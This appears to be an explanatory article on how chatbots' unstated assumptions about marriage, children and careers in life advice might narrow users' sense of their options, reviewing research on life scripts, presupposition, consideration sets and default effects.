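# Chatbots' assumptions about normal life paths and users' sense of what is possible

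## Life advice from chatbots and the assumptions inside it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, using large language models trained on vast amounts of text. People use them for code and paperwork, but also ask for advice about jobs, marriages, debts and degrees. Users rarely describe their whole situation, so a chatbot may fill the gaps with general ideas about how a life normally goes. A *life-path assumption* is something a chatbot takes for granted about a user's career, family or milestones that the user has not mentioned.

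The concern is that people who read many such answers will come to see fewer alternatives to the usual path, or none. Nobody seems to have tested the whole claim, but psychologists and economists have spent decades studying related ones about default options (what a person gets by doing nothing), stereotypes and role models. More recently, computer scientists have begun to check which assumptions about users appear in language models' advice.

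### A promotion in another city

Suppose a 34-year-old tells a chatbot that their employer has offered them a promotion in another city, and asks what to consider. The answer below is invented but plausible.

> Congratulations! A promotion at 34 *puts you on track for senior leadership*, so think hard before turning it down. Talk to *your spouse* early about their job prospects there. Look at the local schools too, since you'll want to be settled *before the kids arrive*. Compare house prices to see whether the raise lets you *buy in a good neighbourhood*.

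The user gave an age, a job offer and the fact that the job is elsewhere. Everything in italics is a guess.

| Words in the invented answer | Life-path assumption | What drops out of view |
|---|---|---|
| "on track for senior leadership" | A career is a ladder and the next rung is worth having | Staying put, changing field, cutting hours, asking for the raise without the move |
| "your spouse" | The user is married | Moving alone; a parent or friend nearby who relies on the user |
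| "before the kids arrive" | The user will have children, and soon | A life without children; children the user already has |
| "buy in a good neighbourhood" | Settling somewhere means owning a house there | Renting for a year, sharing a home, keeping the old flat |

A chatbot can mention a partner without assuming the user has one, as in "If you have a partner, would they move?" When it does guess, a correct guess saves the user a round of questions, and a user who notices a wrong one can correct it in the next message. Guesses that nobody notices are harder to deal with, and they can even be accurate. A married user who hasn't decided whether to have children may read "before the kids arrive" without noticing that the chatbot has treated the decision as made.

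Figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Significant Drop in Share of Young Adults Achieving Four Milestones* (2025) suggest that these guesses fitted the 1970s much better than they fit today. In 1975, 45% of Americans aged 25 to 34 had left the parental home, joined the workforce, married and had children. By 2024, fewer than a quarter had done all four. The most common combination, at about 28%, was working and living independently without having married or had children, compared with only 6% fifty years earlier. The figures cover a ten-year age range, so the full set must be more common at 34 than at 25, and some of the unmarried will marry later. The assumption that the user does paid work holds up better, since each of the five most common combinations in 2024 includes it.

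### From an assumption to a sense of the possible

For an answer like this to narrow someone's life, four things have to happen:

1. The model assumes something about the user that the user never stated.
2. The advice foregrounds the paths that fit the assumption and omits others.
3. The user takes up the advice, by acting on it or by reasoning within its terms.
4. The user's *sense of the possible* changes, meaning which futures they think of, believe attainable and regard as acceptable for someone like them.

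A chatbot's assumptions about a user's life may not change the user's sense of what is possible, because any step in between can fail. A model may assume the user has a spouse and still lay out every option. A user may skim the answer and call a friend. Someone may even take a promotion on a chatbot's advice without changing their mind about which lives are open to them. Each step also reduces the share of conversations affected. Hypothetically, if half of all answers carried an assumption, half of those left out an option that mattered, and half the users who received those reasoned only from the options given, the assumptions would narrow users' thinking in one conversation in eight, and the effect might fade by the following week.

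A person who rejects a chatbot's advice may still have compared only the options it listed. Researchers call the options a person actually weighs, out of all those open to them, the *consideration set*. An answer can shrink this set without persuading the person, so finding that few people follow chatbots' advice would not by itself rule out the concern.

A path can feel inevitable for at least three reasons. No alternative may come to mind, as when the 34-year-old never thinks of asking to do the new job remotely. The alternatives may seem unattainable, as when they think of leaving management for nursing but believe that nobody retrains at their age. Or the alternatives may seem improper, as when they know they could go alone and leave an ailing parent in a sibling's care but feel that a decent person wouldn't.

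These conditions need different measurements. Researchers can test whether alternatives come to mind by asking people to list their options and counting the answers. They can measure attainability by asking people how likely they think they would be to succeed, and propriety by asking how they or their family would judge the choice. The conditions also call for different help. Mentioning remote work may be enough for someone who had not thought of it, but a person who thinks retraining is for other people gains little from reading that it exists.

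### Life scripts and the social clock

The guesses in the invented answer read like one familiar story, which psychologists call a *life script*. In 2004 Dorthe Berntsen and David Rubin described it as a culture's shared idea of which major events a life contains, in what order and at what age. These expectations can differ a good deal from the average of real lives. The script includes only events that have a proper age. Winning the lottery may change everything for the winner, but it isn't in the script because there is no right age for it.

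Moving to another city isn't in the script either. In *Beliefs About Transitional Events*, Shi and Brown (2021) asked 247 Canadians about thirty life events, half from the script, such as marrying, and half outside it, such as relocating. Some participants rated events they had lived through, and others rated events they hadn't, from the viewpoint of an average Canadian. Both groups rated the script events as more normal and more positive, but the two kinds of event hardly differed in their ratings for importance or for how much they changed daily life. The participants were mostly psychology undergraduates, and none of them was giving advice. Still, the result suggests how an adviser who has absorbed the script might go wrong over the promotion, by treating marriage and children as natural and the move as a disruption that needs justifying.

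An older name for this timetable is the *social clock*, a set of expectations about when to marry, have children and so on. Bernice Neugarten, an American psychologist of ageing, argued that people judge themselves "on time" or "off time" by it and adjust their behaviour to it. Feminist Voices, a history project on women in psychology, recounts that Neugarten herself had been off time in education, marriage and motherhood. She also found that adults vary more than children, despite these expectations.

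Social clocks differ sharply between societies. In *Culture and the Social Clock*, Zang and Kim (2025) asked people in the United States and China for the earliest and latest suitable ages for several milestones, and used the gap between the two to measure how strict the clock is. In one of their three studies, with 98 Americans and 100 Chinese respondents, the median latest suitable age for a woman to marry was 80 among Americans and 31 among Chinese respondents. The American and Chinese medians were 40 and 32 for a woman's first child, and 61 and 22 for starting college. If the 34-year-old with the job offer is an unmarried woman, she is three years past the Chinese median for marriage but decades short of the American one.

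Those numbers should be read with caution. Quite a few Americans chose 90, the highest age on the slider, probably because they saw no limit. The samples were small, recruited online and, on the Chinese side, almost entirely college-educated. The Chinese respondents in this study also expected to feel worse about missing a deadline, which is relevant to whether an alternative seems improper. An earlier study of 640 mostly younger people showed no such difference.

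Knowing a user's country is also not enough to determine which life path they consider normal. In *The Normativity of Life Scripts across Cultures and Sub-Cultures*, Hatiboglu and Habermas (2016) predicted that life scripts would be most uniform and conventional in Karabük, a provincial Turkish city, followed by Istanbul, Turkish migrants in Germany, and native Germans. Their results largely confirmed this order.

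A chatbot with users in all these places would need to track such differences, but there is evidence that current models understate them. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared survey ratings of 150 everyday situations in 90 societies with four recent models' estimates of those ratings. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Asking in the local language helped only modestly. The situations concerned everyday conduct, such as flirting, so it is a guess by analogy that models understate differences in the timing of marriage or retirement to the same degree.

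### How many people ask

Chatbot use is now common in the United States, but surveys disagree about how common it is. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the week before the May 2026 poll. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 49% use chatbots at all, up from 33% two years earlier. Weekly use should be lower than overall use, so differences in wording or sampling must account for much of the gap. Some of the users Rainie and Anderson polled said a bot had given them better advice than family or friends might have.

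The most detailed count of requests for life advice comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier found 37,657 conversations, about 6% of the 639,000, in which people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives, with questions such as "Should I…?" Summaries, including one from the University of Michigan, often give the figure as 6% of one million, which would be about 60,000 conversations.

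Health and wellness accounted for 27% of the guidance conversations, work and career for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Career, relationship and money questions, where a life script most obviously applies, made up about half of the guidance conversations and roughly 3% of all conversations left after filtering.

The count misses some relevant conversations because the researchers excluded requests for general information or opinions. A question like "What's a good age to buy a house?" invites an assumption about life paths just as readily as "Should I buy a house?" does. The data also cover only one company's users, and a language model classified the conversations. Anthropic's earlier *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) put "affective" conversations at 2.9% of about 4.5 million. That category included companionship and romantic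 roleplay and required an emotional or psychological motive, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't show that such conversations doubled. The paper also found that people who wanted interpersonal advice were often at a turning point, such as a career change.

Researchers cannot tell from transcripts whom these users would otherwise have asked, and they need trials and follow-up studies to learn whether people follow the advice. In the 2026 sample, 22% mentioned another source of support, such as family or a professional. Some users told Claude they had come because they could not reach or afford a professional. An omitted option is more serious for them, because they may have nobody else to suggest it.

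### How a language model comes to give advice

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, *pretraining*, they run it on an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, or *parameters*, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. If the text usually puts marriage before children, training favours parameters that make that order probable, because they predict the text better, even though nobody enters the order as a rule.

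A pretrained model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers *fine-tune* it by training it further on a narrower set of material, such as example answers and judgements about which of two replies is better. Anthropic reports that it used this stage to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, in Claude's relationship advice. It wrote artificial relationship scenarios, had Claude produce two replies to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles. Choices made during fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken assumptions about life paths that the model learned from its pretraining text. Later audits examine why answers so often settle on the majority pattern.

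Language models can learn when life events typically happen in a society. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey, with each marriage, job and illness written as a line of text. Given the first part of a life, the model correctly predicted both the next event and the age at which it happened 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best conventional method. The ages it generated for marriage and childbirth closely matched the real ones, and it reproduced the shift of mothers into part-time work without being instructed to.

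This is weaker evidence about chatbots than it may look, because the survey records supplied much of the timetable, and forecasting a life is a different task from advising on one. The model also produced varied biographies, whereas some of the simpler methods converged on a single typical one, so the training process does not necessarily limit a language model to one story.

### Terms for reading the evidence

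The most common test of what a model assumes is the *paired audit*. Researchers send a model the same question many times, because its replies vary by chance, and change only the *identity cue*, a detail such as a name, a pronoun or a stated diagnosis that suggests who is asking. To audit the promotion question, they might sign half the messages "Emily" and half "Michael", then compare how often the replies bring up childcare. A paired audit can't detect an assumption that the model makes about everyone. If every reply assumes that the asker has or will have children, researchers will find no difference between Emily and Michael. To detect such an assumption, they need an *unmarked prompt*, a question with no information about the asker's group or circumstances, and an outside standard, such as census figures, to compare the replies with.

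Audits often report an *odds ratio*. Suppose a model recommends the move in 60 of 100 replies to Michael and in 45 of 100 replies to Emily. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 for Michael and 45/55 ≈ 0.82 for Emily, so the odds ratio is about 1.83. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Michael gets the recommendation a third more often (60 against 45), but readers easily misread 1.83 as "83% more likely".

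Experiments on people more often report an *effect size*, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals spread around the average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

If people who read one kind of advice rate the attainability of a career change at 6.0 out of 10 on average, people who read another kind rate it at 5.5, and the standard deviation is 2, the groups differ by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). By Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A difference of 0.25 is hard to see in individuals. If one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group gives the higher rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

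Zang and Kim preregistered two of their three studies, meaning they published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to search their results for something striking and then present it as their prediction. In one of the two studies, Zang and Kim departed from the plan by holding back some measures for a separate paper and dropping a question about graduate school. They reported these changes, which probably don't matter here.

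*Publication bias* is the tendency of researchers to submit, and journals to print, studies that found an effect more readily than studies that found none. This inflates the average published effect. Small studies are affected most because their estimates vary the most by chance, and only the large estimates seem worth publishing. An effect supported by dozens of small positive experiments can therefore shrink greatly or disappear in a large preregistered one.

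## Theories of how an unstated assumption can close off an option

The invented answer about the promotion includes the phrase "before the kids arrive" but no argument that the user should have children. To make sense of the phrase, a reader has to suppose, at least for a moment, that kids are coming. Philosophers of language call this a *presupposition*, an assumption that a sentence relies on without asserting it.

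### What a sentence takes for granted

The philosopher David Lewis (1979) explained how listeners come to accept presuppositions that nobody has stated. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* compares a conversation to a game of baseball, where the score includes runs, innings and strikes, and determines what a player may correctly do next. A conversation's score includes whatever the speakers currently take for granted. In baseball, a batter who walks to first base after three balls has made a mistake, and walking doesn't create the missing fourth ball. But when a speaker says something that requires a missing presupposition, the conversation's score usually changes to include it.

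Lewis called this the *rule of accommodation*. The presupposition comes into existence as the speaker talks, within certain limits and if nobody objects. If someone says out of the blue that all Fred's children are asleep, listeners who knew nothing about Fred will assume he has children, so it would sound odd to add "and Fred has children".

A chatbot that says "When you settle down, you'll want a bigger flat" assumes that the user will settle down. The word "if" would leave that open. A user who replies "No, I like small flats" rejects the advice without challenging the assumption. To challenge it, they would have to stop discussing flats and ask why the chatbot thinks they will settle down at all. If they don't, later replies are likely to build on the assumption, because a language model generates each reply from the conversation so far.

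Another of Lewis's examples, "Even George Lakoff could win," makes sense only if Lakoff, a linguist, is not a leading candidate. Similarly, "even at 45 you could retrain as a nurse" sounds encouraging but assumes that 45-year-olds are unlikely to become nurses.

Lewis thought the line between permitted and forbidden conduct could shift in a similar way, and gave the example of a master and a slave. When the master calls something forbidden, it becomes forbidden because the slave goes along with the master's control, whether from coercion, deference or common purpose. A chatbot has no such authority, so if it writes "you can't really leave your mother at this stage", the line shifts only for a user who already defers to it.

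Lewis argued from examples and ran no experiments, so his account explains how an assumption enters a conversation but not whether people keep it afterward. He noted that people may take something for granted only for the sake of argument. *Lewis*, a handout for an MIT philosophy course, points to another limit, which is that listeners may fill a gap with whatever a sentence requires but may not give up something they already believe. People probably rarely give up beliefs this way, so users who haven't decided whether to have children should be the most likely to let "before the kids arrive" pass.

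### Options that never come to mind

An assumption can also do harm through what the advice leaves out. The arithmetic is simple:

chance of choosing an option = chance that it comes to mind × chance of choosing it once considered

Suppose 1,000 people are in the position of the 34-year-old with the job offer. If half of them think of asking to do the new job remotely, and one in ten of those asks, 50 people ask. If they first read advice that is all about spouses, schools and house prices, and only a fifth think of remote work, the same one-in-ten rate means 20 people ask. The number who ask has dropped by 60%, although nobody has come to think worse of remote work. To make up the loss by persuasion alone, an adviser would have to get one in four of the 200 who still think of remote work to ask.

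This example assumes the second factor stays at 0.1, which may be wrong. If the 300 people who stopped thinking of remote work would never have asked anyway, all 50 requests still come from the other 200, and the omission has not reduced the total. People who badly want something tend to think of it unprompted, so the loss should often be smaller than 60%. It could also be larger, if the people the option would suit best are the ones who stop thinking of it.

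It also matters what the 0.5 stands for. It might be the share of people who think of remote work after an answer that mentions it, with 0.2 the share among people who ask nobody. In that case, an answer that omits remote work leaves people where they already were. Strictly, it narrows their view only if fewer people think of remote work after reading it than would have on their own. That could happen if a tidy list of considerations makes them stop looking, or if they read the omission as advice, as people sometimes read a default as a recommendation. Only a trial that includes a group without a chatbot could show whether it does.

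*Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) builds the same idea into a general economic model of choice. Each available option has its own probability of being noticed, and the person picks their favourite among the options they notice. Suppose the 34-year-old likes remote work best, then moving, then staying put, and notices the option of moving 90% of the time. If they think of remote work half the time, they choose it half the time and move in 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of cases. If they think of remote work only 20% of the time, they move in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases. An observer would then think they mostly wanted to move, although their preferences are the same in both cases.

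Manzini and Mariotti also proved that, if people choose in this way, researchers can recover both preferences and attention from choices alone. In the example, taking remote work off the menu raises the share who move from 45% to 90%, which means that people had been noticing remote work half the time. Taking away the less attractive option of staying put leaves the share who move unchanged. However, the method needs data on many choices from varying menus. Researchers can get such data for groceries, but hardly for marriages or careers, where they have to ask people what they considered.

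In *Recall and Consumer Consideration Sets*, Nedungadi (1990) ran two experiments that changed how easily brands came to mind, then measured which ones people recalled, considered, chose and liked. Choices could shift without any change in how people rated the brands. Nedungadi concluded that people choosing from memory pick a brand only if they recall it and fail to recall others they might have preferred. But people forget brands more easily than long-held ambitions. A user reading a chatbot's list also isn't choosing purely from memory, so the finding applies mainly to options the list leaves out.

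### What people treat as possible

Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences in *How we know what not to think* and concluded that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable.

Phillips and Knobe (2018), in *The psychological representation of modality*, argued that people tend not to represent possibilities that are physically impossible, very improbable or immoral. For example, a woman whose car breaks down on the way to the airport might think of hailing a taxi or calling a friend, but she is unlikely to consider levitating, persuading the airport to delay the flight, or stealing a car. In their theory, people filter out such possibilities unconsciously, even where it makes no sense to do so. They point out that many languages use a single word for all three cases. In English, particles "can't" go faster than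 light, nobody "can" finish a research career without a few mistakes, and you "can't" keep treating your sister that way.

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, tested the moral part of this in three studies. Participants read short stories about people with a problem, such as the broken-down car, and judged whether various solutions were possible, as Phillips (2017) describes in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*. Some of the 144 solutions were ordinary, some physically impossible, some immoral (hijacking a car) and some irrational (selling one's car for a lift to the airport). Half the participants had 1.5 seconds per answer and the other half had as long as they liked. People with time to think rarely called the immoral or irrational actions impossible, while people in a hurry did so almost 40% of the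 time. The time limit made no real difference for ordinary actions. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the moral effect in a registered report, a format in which a journal reviews a study's plan before the researchers collect the data.

Letting a brother look after an ailing parent is very different from hijacking, and nobody decides it in 1.5 seconds. Participants needed only a little reflection to recognize the missing options, but the researchers had already put those options in front of them, so the experiment doesn't show that people would think of them unprompted. Someone who sees care for a parent as their own duty may never ask whether a brother could do it. A chatbot's answer gives them a chance to reconsider if it raises the question, even disapprovingly, but not if it takes the duty for granted.

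The theory could also explain why a path might feel inevitable. Phillips and Knobe propose that people judge an action free only if they represent the possibility of not doing it. Phillips and Cushman found that hurried judgements of possibility were much better than considered ones at predicting whether participants thought a character had been forced to act. By analogy, a person might say on reflection that they could have refused a promotion and still feel that they had no choice. The participants were judging characters in stories, though, and people may see their own choices differently.

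Children, at least, can also treat unfamiliar things as impossible, and they often say that improbable events cannot happen. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* reports that children gave similar answers when asked what could happen and what had happened. They were only somewhat more willing to say that a person could have a pet peacock than that anyone had ever had one. Phillips and Knobe think such answers show a default way of judging possibility that adults learn to override.

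In *Normality* (2017), Bear and Knobe asked 92 people online about 20 quantities, such as hours of television watched a day. One group guessed the average, another gave the ideal and a third said what was normal. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount. The normal amount fell between the other two for 14 of the 20 quantities, about twice as often as expected by chance.

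Bear and Knobe then tested whether learning what is good changes what people find normal. They showed 302 people a hundred pictures of an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar". Each picture appeared for one second with a grade for how well the tool worked for hunting. Some participants saw mostly short stagnars and others mostly long ones, and the length that earned the best grade varied at random. When one group adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, both the average length and the best length influenced their answers. When another group adjusted it to show an average stagnar, the best length did not shift their answers towards it, so the first group had not simply misremembered the average.

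In another of the experiments, people rated a sweet grandmother who knits and tells stories as more typical than one who sometimes gets grumpy and wants to be alone, although they considered the grumpy one more average. Advice such as "it's normal to buy a place in your thirties" may also mix a claim about what is common with approval of it. A user could check the claim against census figures and still come away with the sense that buying at that age is better.

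The quantities closest to family life fit this pattern badly. People put the average number of lifetime romantic partners at 8.04 and the ideal at 4.25, but the normal number at 8.47. The normal number of calls to one's parents was below both the average and the ideal. Only about thirty people answered each question, so these gaps may be noise, but they are a reason not to assume the blend holds for marriage or children.

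The American philosopher Judith Butler argues that language limits what people can imagine. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, apply this to language models, the technology behind chatbots. On their reading of Butler, a language that can describe some experiences of gender and not others limits which ones people consider normal, acceptable or even possible. They gave 16 language models sentence openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and measured the probability each model gave to various endings. Some models gave random words for non-human things a higher probability than words such as "nonbinary" and "genderqueer". The test covered only sentence endings, so it does not show whether the same gap appears in chatbots' advice or affects people who read it.

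### Wishes that shrink to fit

In all these accounts, users can overlook options without any change in what they want, but their wants can change too. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discussed Aesop's fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He called this *adaptive preference formation*, in which people's wants adjust to what they can get through a process they neither choose nor notice. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to be content, and from learning. Someone who tries city life, prefers it, and still prefers it after moving back to the country has learned something, whereas a preference that reverses with every move is merely adaptive.

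Elster worried about any theory that judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. Under such a theory, the fox loses nothing when it is kept from the grapes, since it no longer wants them. The same problem arises when advice is judged by whether users are satisfied with it, because a user whose wishes had shrunk to fit the advice would rate it highly.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu described a similar adjustment in whole social classes. People grow up with dispositions, which he called *habitus*, that reflect the chances of those around them. They come to feel that certain schools or careers are not for people like them, and so rule out what they would probably have failed to get anyway. The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, in a 2004 essay on poverty, treated aspiration more as a skill. Better-off people get more practice at trying routes to a good life and sharing stories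 about them, so they have a denser map of those routes. Appadurai's account is more hopeful than Bourdieu's in this respect, because a chatbot could add to a sparse map by describing unfamiliar routes.

In 1986 the psychologists Hazel Markus and Paula Nurius described *possible selves*, people's ideas of what they might become, would like to become and are afraid of becoming. They argued that people build these from their own experience and from the models and images in their culture and the media. There is also evidence that media and real-life examples can widen aspirations. Chatbots' answers would then be one more source, competing with parents, colleagues and television.

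These theories don't easily apply to a conversation with a chatbot. Elster's fox really couldn't reach the grapes, and Bourdieu's subjects had lived with their poor chances since childhood. A chatbot that writes "when you settle down" doesn't remove any option. It could lead users to adjust their wishes in the same way only if they treated its assumption as information about their chances, and a single remark seems unlikely to outweigh what they know from their own lives.

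Another objection is moral: calling a preference adapted can insult the person who holds it. The philosopher Uma Narayan described women of a Sufi community in Delhi who live in seclusion and veil in public. They resented some parts of the arrangement, valued others and knew well what they would lose by defying it, yet an outsider could easily dismiss their acceptance as the product of oppression. Elizabeth Barnes has made a similar complaint about disability. When disabled people say that they are content with their lives, others discount it as adaptation, and it becomes hard to see what a disabled person could say that would count as evidence.

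The objection applies to life scripts. A woman who wants to be married with children by thirty may have thought it through more carefully than a friend who wants neither, and both wishes have social origins. Researchers who counted every conventional choice as a sign of narrowing would repeat the insult and mismeasure narrowing. If the woman can name several alternatives that were open to her and still wants marriage and children, she has not lost any options.

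### Warming to the likely, resisting pressure

An assumption that makes a future look likely may also lead people to like that future more. Earlier surveys had found that people rate likely events as more desirable, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, but wishful thinking would produce the same pattern, since people may expect what they want. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested whether likelihood itself affects desirability by changing the odds that people saw. Just before the 2000 US presidential election, they gave 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans different information about who was likely to win. Partisans rated either candidate as more desirable when that candidate's chances looked better. In a second study, 203 students rated tuition increases or decreases of varying size and likelihood.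 Unwelcome outcomes seemed better as they became more likely, but only when the stakes were high enough for people to care. The psychologists call this *rationalisation*.

Jack Brehm's theory of *reactance* (1966) predicts instead that when people feel someone is restricting their freedom, they want it back and value the forbidden option more. In an experiment by Brehm and colleagues, people rated a record much more desirable after learning they could not choose it as a gift. On this theory, a chatbot that pushed marriage might make single life more attractive.

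Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people's response to a restriction depends on whether it is certain. They had 76 students read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others that it would do so if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing about a decision, those told the change was certain liked lower limits more, and those told it depended on a vote liked them less. Both effects appeared only among students who drove often.

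The second study, in which 258 Americans considered a ban on using phones while driving, showed the same pattern. Those who thought the ban was certain cared less about using their phones at the wheel, and those who thought it might still fail cared more. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India, which counts against the idea that people merely took a ban's certainty as a sign that it was sensible.

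Both studies were small. In the first, the resistance effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the second spread its participants over eight conditions, with about 32 in each. Later fieldwork supports the claim about rationalisation. *Inaugurating Rationalization* reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, in which people rationalised a change more once it had taken effect. In one, San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably after it began. If rationalisation increases when a change becomes real, a marriage that a chatbot merely forecasts should prompt less of it than one already under way.

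An unnoticed assumption fits neither of the 2012 conditions exactly, because the user reads no announcement, certain or uncertain. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) studied a closer case in *Response to restrictive policies*. They found that people reacted favourably to such policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, and also when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. People seem to resist only when they notice a restriction and have the capacity to object, and a user skimming an answer about house prices may neither notice the assumption nor have that capacity. So rationalisation is a better match than resistance.

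Even so, those participants knew there was a policy and had an opinion about it. A user who reads past "before the kids arrive" may form no opinion about having children, because the question has not come up. The phrase would then have made the prospect neither more attractive nor more irritating, which is closer to the case of options that never come to mind. If so, a blunter sentence may do less to narrow the user's sense of what is possible. "At your age you have to start thinking about children" is ruder, but it makes the decision explicit and gives the user something to argue with.

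## Experiments on default options

When a chatbot writes "before the kids arrive", a user who says nothing goes along with the assumption. People also accept default options by doing nothing, and economists and psychologists have measured the effects in donor registers, pension plans and health insurance. Many of the effects are large, but they are easy to misapply to chatbots because a phrase in an answer, unlike a default on a form, doesn't take effect by itself.

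### Organ donors and pension savers

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein of Columbia University asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined having just moved to a state where people are donors only if they sign up. Another imagined a state where people are donors unless they opt out, and a third had to choose without any default. Changing the default took one mouse click. Of those who started as non-donors, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% of those who started as donors and 79% of those with no default. Other researchers later repeated the experiment in a project with 1,920 participants and got the same result, but they failed to reproduce a similar finding about consent to receiving health information.

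The share of people who chose to be donors was only slightly higher under the donor default than when they had to decide without a default, while the non-donor default nearly halved it. A study that compared only the two defaults would have found a gap of 40 percentage points without showing that almost all of it came from the non-donor default.

The gap was even wider across European countries. Where people had to sign up, recorded consent ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands, even though the Dutch authorities had sent out more than 12 million letters asking people to register. Where people had to opt out, it ranged from 86% in Sweden to almost 100% in Austria. But the opt-out figures include people who have never thought about the question. Johnson and Goldstein also compared actual donations, adjusting for differences in religion, education and transplant systems, and found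 that making donation the default raised the rate only from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, or 16%. Families can still object, and hospitals still need the staff and equipment to use the organs.

A review of such policies, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), likewise treats the default as one factor among many. It also describes a backlash in the Netherlands, where some registered donors changed their status to non-donor.

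In a classic pension study, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) followed a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Of those hired in the year after the change, 86% were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, who had had longer to join. The company put 3% of a new employee's pay into a low-risk fund unless the employee asked for something else. Most of the new savers kept both the rate and the fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. The default therefore also led some people to save at a rate they might not have picked.

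### Why people stay with a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68, or about 27 percentage points in studies of yes-or-no choices. Results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a clear effect in the expected direction, ten found no clear effect, and two found that people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices. A standard check for publication bias suggested that large effects, rather than small ones, were missing from the literature, but such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

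The meta-analysis also tested three explanations, which psychologists call channels:

- *Ease*: staying with the default takes less effort than changing it.
- *Endorsement*: people take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- *Endowment*: people treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss.

Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger the endorsement, endowment and ease channels. Each additional point for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with an effect 0.32 larger. Studies that triggered endowment had effects 0.31 larger. Ease made no detectable difference.

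These figures are rough. The coders agreed only moderately about endorsement and ease, and the channels were not randomly assigned to studies, so studies with strong endorsement may have differed in other ways. Few of the studies made it much harder to leave the default, whereas Chile once replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. Jachimowicz and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that ease doesn't matter.

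The clearest evidence that people take a default as a recommendation comes from four experiments by Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein (2006). In the first, people who were willing to donate their organs were more likely to think that others should donate and that donation should be the default. In the second, people inferred from a policymaker's choice of default whether the policymaker would donate and wanted others to. The third found the same for retirement plans, and the fourth asked people to explain a choice they had made. Other researchers replicated the results of the first three experiments in a preregistered study of 602 Americans.

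Together, the first two experiments suggest that the inference is sensible. If people who favour donation tend to make it the default, the default is evidence of what they think, and a person with no strong view may reasonably give it some weight. *Default pull*, a paper on how defaults shape preferences, suggests that people do this particularly with unfamiliar decisions. It also describes law students whose preferences for contract terms shifted depending on which terms were the default.

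However, endorsement did not explain the default effect in three experiments reported in *Partitioning Default Effects* (Dinner, Johnson and colleagues, 2010). Participants imagined that a contractor had fitted 18 light bulbs in their renovated home and offered to swap them for another type without charging for labour. In the first experiment, with 190 people, 44% chose the cheap, inefficient bulbs when these were already installed, compared with 20% when the efficient ones were. Participants also rated whether they had chosen a bulb because the contractor seemed to want them to, but these ratings did not predict whether they kept the default.

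Dinner and colleagues attribute the default's effect on people's choice of light bulb to the order of their thoughts. Participants wrote down whatever came to mind before choosing, and points in favour of the installed bulb, which was the default, tended to come earlier and in greater numbers. The explanation draws on *query theory*, which holds that people weigh a decision by asking themselves a series of questions, such as "What's good about this one?", and that answering the first makes it harder to find answers to the next. The third experiment, with 126 people, told participants which bulb to think about first. When they began with the installed bulb, the default shifted choices by 39 percentage points. When they began with the alternative, the shift was only 7 points and not statistically significant. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the exact numbers are uncertain, and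 a light bulb is a minor purchase.

Outside the laboratory, some of the strongest defaults seem to work mainly because people pay little attention to the choice. Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, studied Medicare Part D, the US public prescription drug insurance scheme. Low-income members who do not choose a plan receive one at random, and 84% of new members ended up in their assigned plan. In some years, the default for existing members changes from staying in their plan to moving to another, depending on whether the plan's price falls just above or just below a cut-off. This change raised the share who switched plans from almost zero to 97%.

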